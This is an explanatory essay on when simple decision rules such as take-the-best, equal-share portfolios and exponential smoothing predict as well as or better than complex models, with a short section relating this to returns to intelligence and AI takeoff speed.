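# When More Computation Does Not Improve Decisions, and What This Implies for Returns to Intelligence

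## The question and the ideas it rests on

A simple heuristic is a decision rule that deliberately ignores part of the available information. Someone who picks the only brand she recognises on a shelf is using one. Since the 1970s, psychologists, statisticians and forecasters have found tasks in which such rules predict or decide about as well as far more elaborate methods, and sometimes better, even when the additional calculation takes no extra time or effort. The finding bears on the larger question of whether becoming more intelligent stops helping at some point, and if so, where.

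Influenza forecasting offers a small example. Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of visits to US doctors that were flu-related. Its builders picked 45 variables out of 50 million search queries and combined them in a linear model. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared it with a rule that predicts this week's share will equal the share in the most recent official report. The rule uses a single cue and has no parameters to estimate. Over the whole period for which Google's estimates exist, March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. Google revised its model three times during that time, at one point raising the number of variables to about 160.

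The comparison favored the rule, which had last week's figure from the US public health agency, while Google's model had to infer the current week from searches. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also gave the official figure to a regression with two parameters, and it did as well as the rule. On the provisional figures that a forecaster would have had at the time, the regression did slightly better (0.24 against 0.27, with Google at 0.42). So one well-chosen input gave better predictions than 45 worse ones, and the extra fitting made little difference.

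### What free computation is worth

The traditional explanation for why people use simple rules is the accuracy-effort trade-off. On this view, using less information or computation makes a decision less accurate, and is worthwhile only because it saves effort. A traveller who reads three hotel reviews instead of three hundred saves an evening but ends up with a slightly worse hotel. *Homo Heuristicus*, by Gigerenzer and Brighton, describes how entrenched this assumption is. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended using all the available evidence when estimating a probability, and the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that it is irrational not to use observations already on record. Later theories took the effort of searching into account, but still assumed that more information would be better if searching took no effort.

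A less-is-more effect is a case where more information or computation lowers accuracy, even when it takes no extra effort. A simple rule can then be justified by its accuracy alone.

A little notation makes the difference plain. Write *a*(*c*) for the accuracy that a method reaches with *c* units of computation, and *k* for the price of a unit, counted in the same currency as accuracy. A sensible decision-maker picks the *c* that maximises

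*a*(*c*) − *kc*.

On the trade-off view, *a*(*c*) keeps rising, so as *k* falls towards zero the best choice is to calculate more and more, and the reason to use the simple rule disappears. In a less-is-more case, *a*(*c*) peaks at some *c*\* and then falls, so the best choice is *c*\* even when *k* is zero. Only the less-is-more effect, then, implies that computation beyond some point has no value even when it is free.

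Gigerenzer and Brighton hold that using more does harm past a certain point, not that using less is always better. Having extra computation available doesn't make anyone worse off if they can choose not to use it. Past that point, putting it into a more elaborate method doesn't help, but a forecaster could still use it for something else, such as checking which of several rules has the best record, and that might help a great deal.

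"Less" is also ambiguous. Gigerenzer and Brighton use it to cover ignoring cues, the weight each cue deserves, and how the cues depend on one another. Take-the-best, a rule they discuss at length, chooses between two options using the most reliable cue that distinguishes them, so it ignores much of all three. A method that ignores cues uses both less information and less computation, and comparing accuracy alone cannot show which reduction mattered.

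### Risk, uncertainty and keeping score

Researchers who study heuristics say that the accuracy-effort trade-off holds in some kinds of situation and fails in others. They usually separate the two using the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* (Volz and Gigerenzer, 2012) defines risk as a situation in which the decision-maker knows all the options, their consequences and the probabilities. Roulette is the standard example. It defines uncertainty as a situation in which some of this is unknown or unknowable, as when someone decides whom to marry.

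Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, drew a related distinction between "small worlds", which are fully known situations, and large worlds, which are all others. The theory tells people to update probabilities in the light of evidence and then choose the option with the best expected result. Savage thought it gave the best answer in small worlds, but Volz and Gigerenzer quote him as finding it "utterly ridiculous" to apply it to large ones. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, note that for Savage even planning a picnic falls outside a small world, because unexpected things may happen.

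Under risk, then, a simple rule can at best match the full calculation, provided that someone can carry the calculation out. In chess, nobody can. The rules are fully known and the game has an optimal solution, but no computer can find it by working through the possibilities, so players and programs need shortcuts.

The line between risk and uncertainty is less clear than the examples suggest. Volz and Gigerenzer count out-of-sample prediction, which means predicting cases that were not used to fit the model, as "an elementary form of uncertainty". For example, a modeller might estimate a formula for dropout rates on half of Chicago's high schools and then use it to predict the rates at the other half. The modeller knows exactly what the options are and has decent data, and lacks only the true values of the parameters. Someone choosing a spouse knows far less. A reader could therefore accept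 that simple rules predict dropout rates well and still doubt that they work well for decisions like choosing a spouse, or the reverse.

Out-of-sample prediction is still the right test for any claim that a method predicts well. A flexible formula can closely match the schools it was built on, partly because it was fitted to their known results. Only a test on the other half of the schools shows how well it predicts.

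For forecasts in the form of probabilities, a common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not it rains.

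The score also has a floor, which is often surprisingly high. Suppose each of a long series of events has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone can find out beforehand. The best possible forecaster says 0.7 every time and averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. This is the irreducible error, the error that even the best possible predictor makes with the information available. Always saying 0.5 scores 0.25, only 0.04 worse, so two forecasters of very different ability could score almost the same on such questions.

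### Four inputs to a decision

Gigerenzer and Brighton remark that information, computation and time typically go together. In practice they do, and so it is easy to run an experiment on one and draw a conclusion about another. Four things need separate names:

- Computation is the amount of calculation that goes into the information already in hand. In the flu example, fitting 160 variables takes more of it than fitting 45.
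- Data are observations of the task itself, such as another winter of flu reports.
- Prior knowledge, or the prior, is what a method assumes or knows before it meets the data of the task. The one-cue rule has a strong one built in: flu does not change much in a week.
- Intelligence is a general ability to solve problems across many domains, by reasoning, learning, planning and the like. It includes working out that the official figure is worth more than the searches.

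This report's wording for intelligence follows a working definition by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on what very capable AI could do. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence differently in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill by supplying unlimited prior knowledge or training data. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills, over some range of tasks and allowing for how hard those tasks are to generalise to.

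One of Chollet's examples shows that how well people do on a task can depend on prior knowledge as well as intelligence. People shown a small map of points can quickly find nearly the shortest round trip by eye. When asked for the longest round trip, the same people do worse than one of the crudest rules, which is to keep adding the farthest point. Their intelligence hasn't changed, but only the shortest-route task fits perceptual habits that evolved for getting around.

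Intelligence is the hardest of the four ideas to study experimentally, partly because it governs how people use the other three. Volz and Gigerenzer even define it as knowing which heuristic to use in which situation. By that definition, an analyst who discards the 45-variable model and uses last week's figure instead shows intelligence.

This is why an experiment that varies one input does not directly measure the effects of the others. If a model with ten times as many search variables forecasts flu no better, then adding variables did not help that sort of model, but a better epidemiologist might still forecast better. The original flu contest is hard to interpret because Google's model and the one-cue rule differed in data, computation and prior knowledge. The comparison with the two-parameter regression is much easier to interpret, since both methods started from the same official figure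 and the regression only replaced a fixed assumption with an estimate.

Indirect inferences are still possible. If forecasts have already reached the irreducible error, nobody can improve on them with the same information, however intelligent they are. But showing that forecasts have reached it requires an argument about how large the irreducible error is. A tie between two methods is not enough, because both might be equally far above it.

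### Returns to intelligence

Economists define the marginal return to labour or land as how much more a business produces when it gets a little more of that one input. Amodei proposed applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He illustrates marginal returns with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots, so more pilots don't help once the planes run out.

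Returns to intelligence here means how much results in a domain improve when the decision-maker becomes more capable, other things equal. On a graph of results against capability, it is the slope. It depends on the timescale as well as the domain. Amodei suggests, for example, that cleverer particle physicists might do little better with today's scarce data, but they might get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

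The curve can rise steadily, with each step up in capability adding as much as the one before. This might happen for a while in a workshop with a long queue of independent puzzles, each solvable with a little more skill.

It can also rise more and more slowly. Amodei expects this for chaotic systems, where small measurement errors compound and an enormous increase in computing power lets us predict only a little further ahead.

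Performance can also level off at a ceiling. A player who never makes a mistake at noughts and crosses gains nothing from being more intelligent. A ceiling can also come from whatever has to work alongside intelligence, a case the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) quantifies in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Jones measures the return as an elasticity, the percentage by which research speeds up when machine intelligence rises by 1%. In the model, this elasticity can never exceed 1, and it shrinks as the machines get smarter because the tasks they do not perform limit overall progress. If machines account for a third of research spending and bottlenecks are fairly strong, making the machines four times as productive at their tasks speeds up progress by a factor of 1.44. Making them a hundred times as productive raises that factor to about 2.04, and making them infinitely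 productive raises it to 2.25. The ceiling depends on which tasks the machines do, however, and it rises if they take over some of the human ones.

Chollet has conjectured that intelligence itself has a ceiling. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes him comparing gains in intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, in that past some point the ball is round enough. Such a ceiling would limit how far intelligence can increase along the graph's horizontal axis, whatever the shape of the curve.

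Finally, the curve can fall. The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. When two players know how many rounds there will be and reason backwards from the last, they betray each other throughout. Two players who copy each other's previous move can end up with more money. If the ability to reason backwards counts as capability, giving both players more of it can leave them both worse off.

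A less-is-more effect also involves a falling curve, but the curve plots decision quality against computation or information, not intelligence. Concluding that greater intelligence also leads to worse decisions requires a further argument. That argument is not obviously good, since a more capable decision-maker might notice where decision quality peaks and stop computing or gathering information at that point.

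How any such curve bends also depends on the units. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess. Progress in chess programs has been roughly linear in Elo points, the usual rating. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, a system that goes from 99% to 99.9% reliable has gained less than one percentage point, but it has also become ten times less likely to fail. Changing the scale in this way can easily turn diminishing returns into increasing ones, though it cannot turn a rise into a fall, so a claim that returns diminish means little without a stated measure.

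These slopes matter for arguments about takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, especially by improving itself. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. The speed of self-improvement depends on how much each gain in capability speeds up the next, as Ord's equations show. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats that dependence as a set of elasticities, which may drop if human labour, computing power for experiments or data become scarce. The slope for AI research matters most here, and it may differ from the slope for forecasting flu.

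## Why a fitted model can predict worse than a simple rule

Google's flu model lost to a one-cue rule partly because the rule had a better input. But simple rules sometimes beat fitted models even when both have the same data, and then the difference must come from the fitting. Any sample contains both the true pattern and chance features of the cases in it. A flexible model can match both closely, but only the pattern helps it predict new cases.

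### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose someone wants to predict a quantity *y* that equals a true pattern *h* plus random noise, which averages zero and has a variance of σ². They fit a model to a sample and get a prediction *f*. A different sample of the same size would have given a different prediction, so write *m* for the average prediction over all the samples they might have drawn. The error on a new case is then

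*y* − *f* = (*h* − *m*) + (*m* − *f*) + noise.

Squaring this and averaging over samples and new cases gives

expected squared error = (*h* − *m*)² + average of (*f* − *m*)² + σ²,

which is bias squared plus variance plus noise. The cross terms disappear because the gaps between *f* and *m* average zero, and because the noise in a new case has nothing to do with the sample.

Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average answer. Variance is how much the answer changes from one sample to another. Noise is the error that no choice of method can remove. A forecaster who predicts 11°C for London every day has no variance but a large bias. A forecaster who predicts that each date will be the same temperature as last year has almost no bias but a lot of variance, because an unusually warm or cold day last year shifts the forecast for that date.

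Gigerenzer and Brighton show the trade-off using London's mean daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomial curves to random samples of 30 days. A degree-1 polynomial is a straight line, and each further degree allows another bend. A degree-3 curve traces the rise to summer and the slightly steeper fall afterwards, while a degree-12 curve also follows the ups and downs from month to month. Each added degree reduced the error on the sampled days, but on the other days the error fell at first and then rose, and the degree-4 curve predicted best.

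Nobody knows the true pattern behind London's weather, so this example can't show how much of the error is bias. Brighton and Gigerenzer, in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias*, therefore invent a place whose true temperature curve has degree 3, with added measurement noise. They draw several samples of 30 observations, fit a curve to each, and average the curves. The gap between the average curve and the true one gives the bias, and the scatter of the curves around their average gives the variance. Straight lines and degree-2 curves are biased because they can't match the true curve's shape. Curves of degree 3 or more have no bias, but their variance grows with the degree. A degree-2 curve predicts better here than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true curve exactly.

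### An example with averages

The same thing happens with a simple average. For example, an education ministry might want to estimate the average test score at each of several thousand schools. Pupils' scores have a variance of 100 around their school's true average, and the true averages have a variance of 4 between schools. So a pupil's score typically differs from the school's average by about 10 points, but a school's average typically differs from the national average by only about 2. The ministry has the scores of *n* pupils from each school.

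A ministry that wants to estimate each school's mean score could average each school's scores separately or use the national average for every school. With *n* scores per school, the separate averages are unbiased and have a variance of 100/*n*. With thousands of schools, the national average hardly changes from sample to sample, but it ignores the real differences between schools, which gives an average squared error of about 4. The national average therefore has the lower average squared error when 100/*n* is more than 4, that is, when the ministry has fewer than 25 scores per school.

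| Scores per school | Error of separate means | Error of one pooled mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | about 4 |
| 25 | 4 | about 4 |
| 100 | 1 | about 4 |

With five scores per school, the ministry's predictions are five times worse when it uses each school's own mean than when it uses the mean of all the scores. A faster computer wouldn't help, since both calculations are trivial. More scores per school would help, as would knowing roughly how much schools differ, because the ministry could then take a suitably weighted average of the two means, which predicts better than either one alone.

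The crossing point is the noise variance divided by the variance between groups. If the schools' true averages had a variance of 25 instead of 4, separate means would predict as well as the simple method at four scores per school. A simple method can therefore be better in one country and worse in another with the same amount of data.

If the ministry wants to predict a new pupil's score, it must add the noise of 100 to every figure in the table. With five scores per school, the error becomes 120 for separate means and 104 for the pooled mean, so pooling now lowers the total error by only about 13%.

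### Take-the-best and tallying

Most of the evidence on simple heuristics and fitted models concerns choices between two objects, such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. The person choosing has several yes-or-no cues about each object. Take-the-best, which the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996, consists of three steps:

1. Search rule: go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
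2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue on which the two objects differ.
3. Decision rule: choose the object that this cue favours.

If the objects do not differ on any cue, the person guesses. The validity of a cue is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs it can separate:

validity = correct inferences using the cue / possible inferences using the cue

Tallying means counting the cues in favour of each object and choosing the object with more. It uses every cue and gives them all the same weight. Some researchers call it Dawes's rule, after the psychologist Robyn Dawes.

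An invented example shows how the two rules work. The first five libraries below are the training data, and a 1 means the library has the feature. The task is to predict which of two new libraries lends more books.

| Library | Loans a year | Open on Sundays | Car park | Café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Birch | 70,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cedar | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Elm | 30,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
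| Fir | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Validity* | | *5/6* | *3/4* | *4/6* |
| Holly | unknown | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ivy | unknown | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Juniper | unknown | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Larch | unknown | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In six pairs of the training libraries, only one of the two opens on Sundays. That library lends more in five of the six pairs, all except Elm and Cedar. Sunday opening therefore has a validity of 5/6, the highest of the three cues.

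To compare Holly with Ivy, someone using take-the-best checks Sunday opening first. Only Holly opens on Sundays, so they choose Holly without checking the car park or the café. Someone who tallies counts one cue for Holly and two for Ivy, and chooses Ivy. Juniper and Larch both open on Sundays, so someone using take-the-best checks the car park next and chooses Juniper. Someone who tallies counts two cues for each and has to guess.

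In the 1970s Dawes and others compared tallying, which weights all cues equally, with multiple regression, which gives each cue the weight that best fits the data. Equal weights, and even random ones, predicted almost as well as the fitted weights and sometimes better. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that when Dawes presented these results at conferences, eminent attendees told him they were "impossible".

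In 1975, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth worked out that tallying tends to do well compared with regression when the cues explain no more than about half of the variation in outcomes, there are at most ten objects for each cue, and the cues correlate with one another. Weights are hard to estimate under these conditions. If two cues nearly always occur together, for example, the data contain little information about how to divide the weight between them, and the regression may divide it very differently from one sample to the next.

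### Tests on real data

The early comparisons were a little unfair to regression. Researchers fitted it to one half of the data and tested it on the other half, but they did not put tallying through the same test. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999. They used cross-validation, which means repeatedly splitting the data into a part for fitting and a part for testing, and applied it to all the methods. Their 20 data sets covered subjects such as school dropout rates, house prices and the lifespans of mammals, and half of them came from a textbook on regression. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages:

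| Method | Cues looked up | Correct when fitting | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but dropped nine points on new ones, while each of the other methods dropped four. When the researchers asked audiences of experienced decision theorists to predict the result, they usually guessed, wrongly, that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

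Minimalist works like take-the-best except that it goes through the cues in random order. It looks up the fewest cues and predicts worst, so ignoring information does not in itself improve predictions. Take-the-best scores six points higher because it uses the training data to rank the cues by reliability.

The margins between the leading methods are small, and guessing would get 50% right. The economics writer Collins notes in *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off* that take-the-best either beat regression or only matched it, depending on how the researchers set up the contest. The figure of 2.4 cues also counts only the cues used when making a choice. Ranking the cues beforehand requires every cue value for every training object, so take-the-best needs more information overall than the table suggests.

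Regression might also be a weak benchmark. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger methods, including a three-layer neural network and a program that learns decision trees. The task was to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Take-the-best did as well as or better than the other methods when the training set contained up to 40% of the cities, but did worse when it contained more.

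Henry Brighton reanalysed the contest in 2006 and found that Chater and colleagues had tested each method on all the cities, including those it had learned from. This favours methods that memorise their training data. When Brighton used cross-validation instead, take-the-best predicted better than every rival at every sample size. He then analysed 20 data sets and found that the city result was typical.

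In *The bias bias*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) used a version of the city contest to compare take-the-best with logistic regression, decision trees, a neural network, a nearest-neighbour method, a support vector machine and a modified version of take-the-best. The data covered 83 cities and nine cues, such as whether a city has an airport, a university or a top-division football team. At each sample size, they averaged results over 5,000 random splits into training and test cities. Take-the-best outperformed all six rivals at nearly all sample sizes.

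This is good evidence about small tables of yes-or-no cues. But the neural network in the 2015 contest had a single layer, so it was simpler than the one Chater and colleagues used. Even the largest possible training set was tiny by machine-learning standards, and all the methods had no information about Germany beyond the training cities.

### Why variance decides the contest

Having fewer parameters to estimate does not explain why take-the-best wins, because it also beats a modified version with the same structure and the same number of parameters. That version, called greedy take-the-best in the 2015 contest, differs only in how it orders the cues. Take-the-best ranks each cue by its validity over all the pairs it separates, while the greedy version ranks each cue by its validity among the pairs that the earlier cues have left undecided.

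In the library table, Sunday opening comes first in both versions and leaves four training pairs undecided. Among those four, the car park cue separates two pairs and gets one right, and the café cue separates three and gets two right. The greedy version therefore puts the café ahead of the car park, and someone using it would choose Larch over Juniper. This ordering takes into account how the cues depend on one another, but it rests on three pairs for one cue and two for the other, while the original validities rested on six and four. A different result in a single café pair would have reversed the order of the two cues.

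Mathematicians have proved that the greedy ordering fits the known data better, but it predicts less accurately on new cities, where it does about as well as the neural networks and decision trees. Those methods also try to estimate how cues depend on one another, and Gigerenzer and Brighton use the greedy version to represent them.

They then built two artificial worlds in which they knew the true relationship between cues and outcomes, so that they could separate bias from variance. In both, take-the-best had no bias, and nearly all of the difference between the two versions came from variance. The same probably holds for the cities. All the rivals can represent any pattern that take-the-best can, so take-the-best has no advantage in bias, and if it predicts better, it must be because its variance is lower.

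Brighton and Gigerenzer cite an example from outside psychology, a 2004 analysis of a contest to predict who would buy insurance. The analysis found that differences in the entries' performance came overwhelmingly from variance. The winning method, naive Bayes, assumes, usually wrongly, that the cues are unrelated once the outcome is known.

Some ways of reducing variance take more computation, such as averaging the forecasts of many models instead of using one.

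### Where take-the-best loses

Take-the-best did badly in the artificial world that looked most favourable to it. Earlier work had proved that take-the-best agrees with a weighted sum of the cues whenever each weight is at least as large as all the later ones put together, as with weights of 4, 2 and 1. No combination of later cues can then overturn an earlier one, so ignoring them does not change the decision.

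The "binary" environment has this structure. With three cues it contains eight objects, ranked 1 to 8, and each object's cue values are the digits of a binary number from 000 to 111. The first cue separates the top four objects from the bottom four, the second divides each half, and the third divides each remaining pair. Someone who knows the right order of the cues therefore never makes a mistake.

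But a learner with a small sample has to estimate that order. Over all pairs, the second cue has a validity of 12/16, or 0.75, and the third has 10/16, or 0.625, so a few unlucky observations can easily reverse their order. The greedy version is less prone to this error because it compares the two cues only on pairs where the first cue ties. On those pairs, the second cue is always right, while the third is right only three times out of four. Taking account of how cues depend on one another therefore lowers the variance here, and the greedy version predicts better until there are enough data for both.

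In the other artificial world, the "Guttman" environment, each cue marks a cut-off on a single scale. A cue that separates two objects is always right, so no ordering of the cues can lead to a wrong choice. Take-the-best beats the greedy version there by a wide margin. One reason may be that the greedy version computes its later validities from ever smaller sets of pairs, though Brighton and Gigerenzer leave this for future research.

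The best rule also depends on the environment. Hogarth and Karelaia analysed choices with three to five yes-or-no cues and found that take-the-best works well in many environments, but that hybrids that combine it with equal weights do better in some. Variance also shrinks as a sample grows, so a flexible method that predicts worse than a simple rule with 20 observations may predict better with 2,000.

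### Equal shares against optimal portfolios

The best-known financial case uses much more data and compares a simple rule with a more powerful method. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to divide money between assets to get the highest expected return for a given amount of risk. His method needs the expected return of each asset, the variance of its returns, and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far two assets rise and fall together. That means 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The 1/*N* rule puts an equal share into each of the *N* assets and needs no estimates. Markowitz later won a Nobel prize for his method, but said he had split his own retirement money equally between stocks and bonds.

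In *1/N* (a 2006 working paper, published in a journal in 2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared equal shares with 14 other models on seven sets of monthly returns. The other models included Markowitz's original method, several versions designed to cope with estimation error, some that ignored expected returns and minimised risk, and some that banned negative holdings. Each month, the researchers estimated each model's inputs from the previous 60 or 120 months, chose a portfolio, and recorded its return in the following month.

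One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. They also computed the best ratio an investor could have achieved with hindsight, by applying Markowitz's method to the whole period at once. Three of the data sets show how much of it was out of reach:

| Assets | Markowitz with hindsight | Markowitz using past data | Equal shares |
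|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International stock indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value | 0.54 | −0.00 | 0.18 |

Optimising with perfect estimates would have roughly doubled or tripled the ratio in the first and last rows, but with real estimates it did worse than equal shares in all three rows. The more refined models did better than Markowitz's original, and a few beat equal shares on particular data sets, but none beat it consistently. Equal shares ranked first of the 15 methods on one measure of risk-adjusted return, second for low trading volume, and fifth on the Sharpe ratio.

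DeMiguel and colleagues explain the failure with an example of two nearly identical assets. Both have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio splits the money equally between them. But if an investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, Markowitz's formula puts 635% of the money into the first asset and −535% into the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. In the real data, some weights for the US industry portfolios exceeded 900,000%.

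How much data would the optimiser need? If the investor knows the variances and covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns from *M* months of data, equal shares do better on average as long as

*N*/*M* > *S*ₒ² − *S*ₑ²,

where *S*ₒ is the true Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio and *S*ₑ that of equal shares. The inequality has the same form as the school example. The left side is the cost of estimating, which shrinks as data accumulate. The right side is the fixed cost of ignoring real differences between assets.

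DeMiguel and colleagues used values of 0.15 and 0.12 to represent the US stock market. The right side is then 0.0225 − 0.0144 = 0.0081, so 25 assets require 25/0.0081, or about 3,090 months of data, which is more than 250 years. Fifty assets require twice as much, which is the source of a popular claim that investors would need 500 years of data. An investor who also has to estimate the covariances needs even more.

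But the number depends heavily on the assumed gap. If the best portfolio has a ratio of 0.40 and equal shares have 0.20, the same formula gives about 208 months for 25 assets, or 17 years. The 500-year figure therefore applies only to one method, one number of assets and one assumed gap. DeMiguel and colleagues expected optimising to do better when records are long, assets are few and the potential gain is large. They offered 1/*N* as a benchmark and said they were not recommending it as a strategy.

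### The replies

Some critics think the test was unfair to the optimisers. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argues that the short rolling windows produced expected returns that no sensible investor would believe. In one of its examples, recounted by Collins in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, the five years before February 2009, which included the financial crisis, implied an expected return of −5.66% on US shares and about 3% on bonds. An investor who took those figures literally would never have held shares. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer records, or simple but plausible assumptions about returns, the optimised portfolios usually beat an equal split. They restated the case in 2025 on the website of State Street, a financial firm with an interest in selling such methods.

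*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) argues that even modest forecasting ability makes optimising worthwhile, and that an investor with this ability gains from considering more assets. This fits the formula, because better forecasts reduce the loss from estimation error without requiring centuries of data. Collins doubts whether many investors have such ability, and the paper can't settle that question because it assumes they do.

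Optimising rules that earlier papers reported as better than 1/*N* have done poorly in later tests. Li found that such rules significantly beat 1/*N* in no more than 10% of data sets, and that most did worse than it overall. Gelmini (2024) replicated the original study and found that changing the estimation window or the holding period did not produce systematically better results than 1/*N* either. When researchers try many methods on familiar data and publish the winners, some of the reported improvements will be luck. Collins cites a 2018 analysis in which most of the apparent gains disappeared after a correction for this.

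Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, partly reconcile the two sides. They prove that the usual estimated portfolios cannot reach the best possible Sharpe ratio when the number of assets is large relative to the sample. They also show that equal shares approach the optimum as assets are added, if a single common factor drives returns and the remaining risks cancel out. But an investor with few assets can beat equal shares by mixing them with an estimated portfolio, and an investor with many assets can do so by adding strategies based on known market anomalies or machine learning, if those strategies are profitable.

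There is strong evidence against optimising on raw estimates from five or ten years of returns, but much weaker evidence against optimising with good forecasts. The 1/*N* rule also requires some judgement, because somebody has to choose the *N* assets. Collins points out that an investor offered two bond funds and three share funds could count five assets and put 60% into shares, or count two kinds of asset and put 50% into shares.

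## How simple rules have fared against complex models in practice

Take-the-best and equal shares come from fields with small samples and noisy outcomes, so they might be special cases. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) is a much wider survey of published studies that compared a simple forecasting method with a complex one. It covers 97 comparisons from 32 papers, on subjects such as television audiences, air travel and elections. The simple method was more accurate or about equally accurate in 81 of the 97 comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

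Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, however many variables it has. This definition is broader than that of a simple heuristic, which must ignore some information. Andreas Graefe took nine regression models of US presidential elections and put all 27 of their variables into a single model with equal weights. Its error was 48% lower than the typical model's and 29% lower than the best model's. Graefe's model used more information than any of the nine and skipped only the step of estimating the weights, but Green and Armstrong count its result as evidence for simplicity.

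Green and Armstrong themselves rated the methods, and they describe their totals as crude. But they repeatedly asked other researchers for evidence that complexity helps. They received little usable evidence, partly because people sent studies about the number of variables, which their definition of complexity excludes.

A bigger problem is that many of the complex methods were weak. Much of the evidence comes from the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982. The organisers release a large set of time series without the latest values, which entrants try to predict. Green and Armstrong compared the average error of the complex methods with that of a few simple ones, including exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives the recent ones more weight. The simple methods' errors were 34% smaller in the first competition, 27% smaller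 in the second and less than 1% smaller in the third. Green and Armstrong suspect that by then entrants had learned which complex methods failed badly and had stopped submitting them. If so, the 27% figure for all the papers is better evidence about bad complex methods than about the best ones.

### From M3 to M6

The third competition, M3, covered 3,003 series, and its results appeared in 2000. Statisticians later showed that the winner, the Theta method, amounts to exponential smoothing with a steady drift added. A neural network was 3.4% less accurate than a smoothing method that gradually flattens the trend.

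The M4 forecasting competition in 2018 used 100,000 time series, and a more complex method won. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, used exponential smoothing to follow the level and seasonal pattern of each series, and trained a neural network on many series at once to predict the rest. This hybrid beat the organisers' benchmark, a simple average of three smoothing methods, by a little under 10%. All six entries that relied on machine learning alone did worse than the benchmark.

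Machine learning clearly won the M5 forecasting competition (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). Entrants forecast 28 days of Walmart's sales in 42,840 series, which ranged from single products in single stores to the total across ten stores. The best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks smoothed the past sales of each product in each store and added up the results. The winning team's error was 22.4% lower than that benchmark's. The strongest entries relied heavily on gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Some of the 22.4% may come from better data, because entrants could also use prices, promotions and special events, while the smoothing benchmark used only past sales.

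Most entrants in the M5 forecasting competition did far worse than the winners. Of 5,507 teams, 48.4% beat a forecast of no change, 35.8% beat a forecast that repeated the last seasonal pattern, and only 7.5% beat the best benchmark, exponential smoothing. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, suggests half-seriously that forecasters should start by assuming they have a 7.5% chance of beating exponential smoothing.

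That figure probably understates the chances of a team that tries hard. Most teams submitted only once, and some may have lost interest. The benchmark was also the best of 24 methods, and a company choosing beforehand wouldn't know which one that would be. Still, the figure shows that an off-the-shelf machine-learning model does not automatically beat smoothing. If every team had entered its most accurate submission, 12.2% would have beaten the benchmark. Part of that increase comes from choosing in hindsight, since a team with many submissions will usually have had a lucky one, but Makridakis and colleagues think many teams picked the wrong model because their validation scores were misleading.

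Kolassa found that even the winning entry beat smoothing on only 58.5% of the individual series, and that smoothing beat all five prize-winning teams on 19.3% of them. The scoring gave more weight to products that brought in more money, so teams had reason to concentrate on those. Kolassa also points out that Walmart runs few promotions, which makes its sales easier to forecast by smoothing. At a shop with constant special offers, a model that accounts for the offers should have a larger advantage.

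Better forecasts may not lead to better decisions, either. Kolassa gives the example of a shop that has run out of a product and can order it only in packs of eight. It will order one pack whether the forecast is four sales or six. At one European retailer he worked with, only 168 of 929 products came in packs of one.

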